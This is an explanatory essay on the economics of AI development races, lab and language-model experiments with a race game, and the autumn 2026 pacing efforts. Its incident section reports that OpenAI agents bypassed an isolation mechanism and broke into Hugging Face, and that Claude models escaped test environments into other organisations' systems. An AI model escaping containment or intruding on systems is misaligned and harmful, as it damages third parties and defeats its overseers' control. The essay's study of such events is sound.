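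*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, treats the danger as a step risk, which comes from developing the technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* treats it as a state risk, so existing models above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up.

The difference matters a great deal for firms that have already raced ahead. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.10, if safety research needs three years to catch up, a joint pause carries a 26 percent chance of disaster during the wait but is still worth slightly more to the firms than racing (6.8 against 6.7). If the research needs four years, the pause is worth only 6.2, and the firms do better by continuing to race. The two options are worth the same when the wait is about 3.2 years.

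With these numbers, firms that start level on the threshold pass that point after racing for about 3.2 years. Beyond it, even the pacing profile tells both firms to race. So racing can use up the chance to pace, and a joint slowdown that both firms would accept today may be one that neither would accept a few years later. (This concerns what the firms want. For everyone else, a third of a chance of disaster is still much better than a race that ends in one.)

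A pause helps in this model because the threshold keeps rising while the firms do not advance. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) objects to analyses that assume stagnation is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, further development can lower the total risk by bringing forward technical solutions, or by making society richer and more willing to pay for safety. The paper concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is an argument against stopping all technological development, and it counts against a pause in AI capabilities only to the extent that safety research needs more capable models.

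### What developers can see of each other

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time L. A firm that secretly speeds up from g to full speed then builds a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing, but it cannot undo the lead.

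The formula gives the longest delay at which firms can still sustain pacing. In the worked case, this limit is half a year at a hazard of 0.055, one year at 0.06, and nearly six years at 0.10. Below 0.05, no delay is short enough, and at 0.15 or above, firms can sustain pacing at any delay. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms would gain only a little from pacing.

These times also depend on how fast the industry moves. If profits, safety research and the hazard all changed ten times as fast, and firms were correspondingly less patient, the one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks.

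Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Their analysis assumes that only released AI models create danger. If hidden models are dangerous too, a firm that cheats exposes itself to the danger before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive, but its rival also faces a danger it doesn't know about.

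This recommendation involves a different kind of knowledge from the kind that raises the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, so the two don't necessarily conflict. In that earlier model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice that nobody can respond to. In the later model, a firm learns whether its rival is keeping to the slower pace and can act on what it learns. An inspector who only confirmed that both firms were doing so would tell each firm much about its rival's pace and little about its rival's strength.

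Better monitoring can still backfire when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, and each firm fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm considers its rival only about 8 percent likely to be rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other firm, both can still manage to stop at the same time. If it takes between 2.3 years and about seven months, they race in every equilibrium, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped has become cheap and each firm prefers to wait. Only with still faster news is it worth going first. (The paper does not fix the unit of time, so the years are only one way to read it.)

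The problem arises because each firm wants another firm to stop first. An agreement to let inspectors in before anyone has to stop might avoid this, but it would require trust the firms lack.

### Which way the assumptions tilt the result

The model has only two firms, fewer than the AI race, and evidence from other models suggests that this makes pacing look too easy. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers that copy whichever behaviour has paid best. When supremacy is close and ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, pairs of developers end up acting unsafely, against their common interest, if the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, they learn to be safe. With more developers in each race, the unsafe range grows and the safe range disappears, because at least one developer is more likely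 to be reckless and win.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

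Both firms in the model also have the same profits and patience. Real developers differ, and pacing lasts only if each of them prefers it. Whether a slowdown holds therefore depends on the developer that gains most from going fast, so this assumption also makes pacing look easier to sustain than it is. The exception is when one firm is so far ahead that it can slow down without losing first place. In *Racing to the Precipice*, such a leader has room for caution, but Anthropic's lead this summer was too brief for that.

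Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms agree on how large the hazard is, but actual estimates vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a baseline of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from development at full speed, and cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. This disagreement makes racing more likely. Suppose one firm in the worked case believes the hazard is 0.10 and the other believes it is 0.02. The first would be willing to pace, but the second expects to get 14.3 from racing and 10 from pacing, so it races. With several developers, the most optimistic one sets the speed, even if most of the others are right about the hazard.

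Development costs nothing in the model, which biases its results towards racing. A real developer could save money on chips, electricity and researchers by slowing down. It would save less if it had already signed contracts for its data centres, because it would have to pay for them whether or not it used them to train a new AI system.

The model also leaves out what a firm can learn by letting others go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. This is another reason the pressure to race may be weaker than Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply. Learning from rivals probably matters more for product releases than for research, since a company can watch how a rival's product behaves but sees much less of the rival's research.

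The hardest assumption to defend is that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Developers do much of the safety research themselves, using computing power that could otherwise go to customers or new capabilities. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent, without delaying any new capability. To the extent that firms can raise g this way, they can do more to make pacing worthwhile than the fixed-rate model allows. But each firm also benefits from its rival's safety research, so each has a reason to leave that research to the other.

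Racing may also lower g. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to check AI's work is becoming the scarce resource. When AI takes over routine work, fewer beginners gain the experience needed to become expert checkers, while existing experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. If that is right, a fast race slows the rise of the safety threshold as well as outpacing it, and the model makes racing look safer than it is.

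More capable AI systems could have the opposite effect if they take over a large share of safety research. The threshold would then rise faster during a race and more slowly during a pause, so the model would make pausing look better than it is. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people can still tell good safety research from bad when an AI has done it.

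## How strongly rivalry pushes developers: a calibrated model and two experiments

The models so far show when rivals will race, but not how much faster they go than they would under a common speed limit. The economist Li Gan calculates the difference in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months.

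Gan took both the 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75 percent is assumed in the scenario, not estimated, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The model therefore shows how fast self-interested developers would go if AI were that dangerous, not how dangerous AI is.

### The prize and the shared danger

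Each developer in the model picks a fixed share of its compute for capability research, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge builds up, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. Slower development gives this knowledge time to grow, but it also means more months of exposure to the AI models that already exist. With Gan's main numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so slower development makes a catastrophe less likely.

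Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. A total of H gives a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe, so a 75 percent chance corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Developers slow down until another month of delay would reduce the total by less than the *hurdle*, Gan's term for the smallest reduction worth a month's wait. Gan states the hurdle in percent, where 1 percent is a reduction of 0.01 in the total.

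When the same rule applies to every developer, the only cost of a month's delay is that profits arrive a month later, so the hurdle is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. Two forces raise the hurdle above that rate when each developer chooses alone.

The *hazard externality* is the part of the danger that a developer causes but does not bear. A catastrophe at any of the three developers would destroy all three businesses, so each bears only a third of the losses it risks by moving fast. This triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent.

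The other force is the contest for a commercial prize, which in the main scenario is worth three times as much as the rest of one developer's business. A developer who is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Under a rule common to all three, the prize gives no reason to hurry, because one of them wins it however fast they go.

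With N developers, a discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's total value, and a number κ for how strongly a lead improves the odds, the full hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month.

This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes one force or both. (The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

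| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with neither force | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the externality. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, its removal accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the reduction.

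The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the losses needs three times as much hazard reduction to give up a given private benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize. The contest therefore adds 7.5 percent to the hurdle with the externality, but only 2.5 percent without it. The other 5 percent arises only when both forces are present, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. Gan reports the average over the two orders, 65 percent.

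The contest's strength is also less certain than these figures make it look. Gan had no data on how much a month's lead is worth, so Gan assumed that racing developers use half of their compute for capability research and set κ to the value that makes this their best choice. The model therefore attributes to the contest whatever part of that share is not explained by impatience and the externality. If developers go fast for some other reason, such as believing that the danger is small, the model counts that as competition for the prize.

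### How far the results depend on the assumed danger

At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule still lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent. The contest now accounts for 69 percent of the difference if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the externality now accounts for more of the difference than the contest does.

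Below about 11.8 percent, the calibration fails. Another month of delay then reduces the hazard so little that developers would spend more than half their compute on research even if speed did not improve their chances of winning the prize. The survey medians of 5 to 10 percent fall in this range. Gan replies that the model assumes a takeoff at full speed, so its probability should be higher than a general estimate of AI risk. That is reasonable, but a developer's own belief determines its choice. If the head of a company puts the danger at 8 percent, the model can explain the race without assuming any rivalry.

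The calibration also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50 percent research the best choice. The same total danger falls within fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and a developer gains more safety by hurrying through. When Gan keeps κ at its original value, developers facing a 9- or 12-month period still race, putting 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

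The fit also depends on how much delay reduces the risk. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The fit breaks down if the pause leaves that chance at 49 percent or more, or if state risk, the danger from having the models rather than from building them, makes up more than about 79 percent of the hazard. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the hazard, and even a common rule would not make developers slow down.

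The 69-month figure is less reliable than the direction of the result. The developers in Gan's model care about the value of their business at the end of the period, not revenue along the way, so they lose little except time by nearly stopping research. A rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent.

### Restraint, audits and more rivals

If one of the three developers adopts the common-rule pace alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is only 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if all three followed it. If the prize were worth less than three times the rest of a developer's business, a small act of restraint by one developer would make its rivals speed up instead.

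The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as described in an article by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), gives more reason for hope about being the first to slow down. In that model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Both results imply that restraint can spread, but Gan's numbers suggest that it may not spread far, and a promise that the developer could quietly break would presumably achieve less.

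Safety audits do not remove developers' reason to hurry. Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit. If every developer had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing developers would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, taking compute away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule.

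More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it added 25 percent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed would drop to 63 percent. Developers would respond by going faster, which would bring it back up to 66 percent. Safety work still helps in both cases, but part of the gain turns into speed. (The model treats audits only as a way to increase or improve safety research. An audit that stopped a dangerous release would help in a way that Gan does not calculate.)

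The number of rivals also matters. A single developer would go at the common-rule pace, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds its own full hazard, each may race less hard, but the total danger still grows in the cases Gan calculated.

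The result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on splitting an industry among more firms supports the same conclusion. Their co-author Wioletta Dziuda explains in the Harris School article that firms in that model may race even at an expected loss, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so they may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring the goal closer, but the effect on risk depends on the size of the market. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms use them for safety work as well as speed. Limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain could therefore work better than restricting compute for everyone.

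Polborn (2025), written a year earlier by one of the same authors, reached the opposite conclusion about extra rivals. In its model, all players end up equally reckless even if they value the prize differently, and adding players beyond the second makes them less reckless. The danger comes from having at least two players. Gan's numbers partly fit this, since going from one developer to two adds 47 percentage points, more than all later steps together. On this view, a merger that reduced five frontier developers to four would do little to reduce the danger, and in Polborn's model it would make matters worse.

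Gan's most surprising result is that if all developers open-sourced their capability findings immediately, both forces would disappear and total research would fall to the common-rule level. Everyone would work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would end. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so a developer deciding how much to contribute would weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit of speed.

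Real open source falls well short of this. A developer that publishes after six months still has a six-month lead, and any findings it keeps private give it a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to published findings. In Gan's model, a catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation does not include the harm that criminals could do with published methods.

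### People in a laboratory race

The developers in Gan's model calculate their best choice perfectly, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a small race online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and paired at random. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round.

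A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more at once:

| Player's payoff in one round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, which gives nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or each player got 50 if they were tied. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned, but a player who finished behind faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent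 risk.

To see what theory predicts, take players who choose one action at the start and never change it. Over nine rounds, two safe players each earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. If p is the maximum risk, average earnings are:

| Player's average earnings | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Playing safe is the best reply to a safe rival when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), which means p is at least about 0.515. Playing unsafe is the best reply to an unsafe rival when 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, which means p is at most about 0.921. So both players playing unsafe is the only equilibrium when p is below 0.515, both playing safe is the only one when p is above 0.921, and both outcomes are equilibria in between. Both players do better when both play safe than when both play unsafe once p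 exceeds 0.132, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma from 0.132 to 0.515 and a stag hunt from 0.515 to 0.921.

The 60 and 90 percent groups both faced a stag hunt, but with very different thresholds for playing safe. A player in the 60 percent group should play safe only if it is at least 68 percent sure that its rival will, while a player in the 90 percent group needs to be only 3 percent sure. One would therefore expect much safer play in the 90 percent group.

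From the second round on, participants instead chose unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance, and it showed no effect. They later added the 10 percent group, which chose unsafe 64 percent of the time, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

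The rival's last move did predict whether a participant played unsafe. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 2.3 times as high. At those odds, someone who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would do so about 70 percent of the time. Participants who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make one later.

The effect in the paper's title, the fear of falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, a participant's odds of playing unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move. When the participant had just played unsafe, the estimates reverse, with slightly more unsafe play among those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns in exploratory analyses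 after their planned tests had failed. The response to a rival's last move is strong enough to take seriously, but the fear of falling behind needs a new experiment designed to test it.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against itself, and compared them with 340 of the human players. None of the leading models of December 2026 was among them. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied widely:

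| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The averages don't show that people played in more varied ways than most models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven typical patterns and found all eleven among the people, while most models kept to a few. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns that began with both players choosing safe, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half its games fitted no common pattern.

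The models also reacted differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost always at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. Game theory predicts this kind of sharp switch, but people did not make it. The three Gemini models played unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still did so more than half the time at 90 percent. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level.

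A sentence in the prompt could outweigh all of this. Telling a model that its company's executive was a strong risk-taker rather than very cautious raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI systems advise on how fast to develop AI, the wording of the request could affect their advice more than the danger does.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models may have understood the game better, but their choices alone are not enough to tell.

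In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues tested only the two small GPT models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results don't support a simple rule that more rivals mean more risk, but they don't refute Gan's either, because the payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of players. Pham and colleagues also ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and had no matching two-player race for comparison.

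The races with more players revealed a problem with measuring the fear of falling behind. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). With a risk-taking executive, the leaders took more risks than those in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because unsafe moves put a player in the lead, so the leaders are mostly players who were already taking risks. The same effect could make the human results harder to interpret, since winners had played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

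### From a two-pound prize to a company

The prize in the human experiment was £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. An unsafe choice earned about three pence more per round than a safe one. With so little at stake, some participants may have cared more about winning than about the money, or may not have worked out what a 90 percent risk meant for them. A company with billions at stake has staff who can do that calculation, so the experiment doesn't show that AI developers would ignore the difference between a 60 and a 90 percent risk.

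The game also leaves out the hazard externality, since a setback hurt only the winner. In an AI catastrophe, the cautious developer would suffer along with the reckless one. The experiments therefore show how people compete for a prize, but not how they behave when others bear most of the danger. Participants could see each other's last choice and accumulated risk, but they could not talk or sign agreements, as companies could do to slow down together.

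Theory poorly predicted how much people would risk. Pham and colleagues report predictions from a simulated population where successful strategies spread, including strategies that copy the rival's last move. The predicted rates of unsafe play were 99 percent at the lowest maximum risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest, while the actual rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The simulation came closer only after Fernández Domingos and Han made its players respond weakly to payoffs and change strategy at random more often. Developers' behavior may also change more gradually with risk than the sharp thresholds in models of the AI race suggest. Developers might race less than predicted when the danger is small, and keep racing when it is so large that stopping would clearly be better for them.

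How strongly people react to each other's moves matters more for AI than their exact rates of risk-taking. In Gan's model, developers consider their rivals' speeds when they choose their own, but they cannot change speed during the race, so the model may miss how haste or restraint can spread from one move to the next. The experiment suggests that a rival's visible behaviour can influence people more than a known risk shown on their screens. AI developers can see each other's releases but disagree about the size of the danger, so they have even more reason to watch their rivals.

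## The attempt to slow AI development in autumn 2026

Several events in the second half of 2026 tested whether the path of AI development is stable. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI twice interrupted its own work, rival chief executives agreed that development was going too fast, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Even so, all three leading developers had released new flagship models by mid-November.

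### The incident and the open letter

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model involved had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The damage was small, but Amodei estimated in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

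Anthropic and Meta had incidents as well as OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident.

In late July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the letter's page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

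The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need. This is a narrower request than the call to slow down described in news reports such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories explain that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Developers in a stag hunt would describe their position this way, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma could too.

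### Amodei's three steps

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By 12 September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. A few days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

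Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Amodei compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have something to study. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

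The essay proposes three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees, so that the team can check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
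3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Only the first step was a commitment, and it bound only Anthropic, which called on governments to require the same of others. It is also a step towards verification, which does not slow development by itself, because an evaluator can report that a company is going too fast but can't make it stop.

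Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly posted that they agreed on the need for a slower pace, as Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, adds that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down, and that the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. The delay was short, and GPT-6 Astra was in Artificial Analysis's rankings before the end of the month.

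### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company was stopping some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

The second pause went further. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

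These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two without disaster for its business. They are weaker evidence that it would hold back for long. OpenAI stopped to repair its own containment and resumed once it had done so, as a developer that fully intended to keep racing would do after a bad enough accident. It did not stop launching products. On 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, it presented a personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more independent, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

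### The White House accord

On the same day, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for AI that far surpasses people.

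Mascellino sets out the four layers of controls and audits that the accord asks of companies with frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
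3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The accord mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules for now. It doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI, and there are no penalties for ignoring it. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

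Deutscher points out that the signatories already had several of these practices, and that makes the accord easy to keep. Judging by Gan's model, audits without a speed limit leave much of the pressure to hurry in place. The accord could still matter if an independent board committee one day blocks a release that the chief executive wants. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

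Others were already asking for more. The day before the signing, AI pioneers and executives warned that time to act might run out once AI begins to improve itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). Several heads of state published a joint call for control of frontier models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, replied with *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Two weeks later, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in asking for a global oversight body, according to The News International (2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*).

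### Back to releasing models

Google released a new large model the day after the accord, and three more by 18 November. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. Anthropic also had a record-breaking stock market debut that month. Judging by the releases, the accord slowed the race for a few weeks at most.

Model releases, however, lag behind changes in development. A model released in November may have finished pretraining months earlier, so a slowdown that began in September would barely show in the autumn's rankings. Training schedules respond sooner, and Anthropic did change its own.

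In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. No accident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

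Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's five-point lead in the rankings over the summer, for example, lasted only about three months. But six weeks is about a tenth of the extra year Amodei had wanted in September.

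Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that companies can keep investors without racing, since an admitted delay should otherwise have lowered the price. Other news also moves shares, and investors may have been pleased about better security or thought the delay too short to matter.

### How much a 14-day wait slows anything

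Anthropic's other new measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times reads the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says the waiting period may get longer.

The wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because the company can go on using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one does. Then 14 days of work with the old model achieve as much as 14/k days with the new one, and the company loses 14 − 14/k days:

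| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 72 days |

So the wait slows progress only slightly while each model is a little better at research than the last, and slows it more if self-improvement accelerates. It also limits the number of generations in a year, where each model helps to build the next, to at most 26 with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait has little effect as long as each generation takes months.

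Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, can hardly find words for the offer. In September, he compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe course is to stop the car. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the 50 to 85 in light of the numbers. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days would add at most twelve weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei said in September would be useful. The longer waits might therefore do what the essays promise, but the shorter ones, which Anthropic has adopted, would not.

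Postponing a training run may delay progress in capabilities by less than the length of the postponement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Researchers can keep improving the algorithms while a training run waits, so the model that starts training in January may be better than the one that would have started in November.

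Kaplan also discloses that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. A speed limit that counted only operations would miss some of the models it was meant to slow. Pacing would have to depend on measured capabilities, which are harder to define and easier to dispute.

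### From voluntary steps to law

Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and the law would also control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The first three principles would mostly make it a legal requirement to do what the accord recommends, while the last two go beyond the accord because they would restrict the speed of development.

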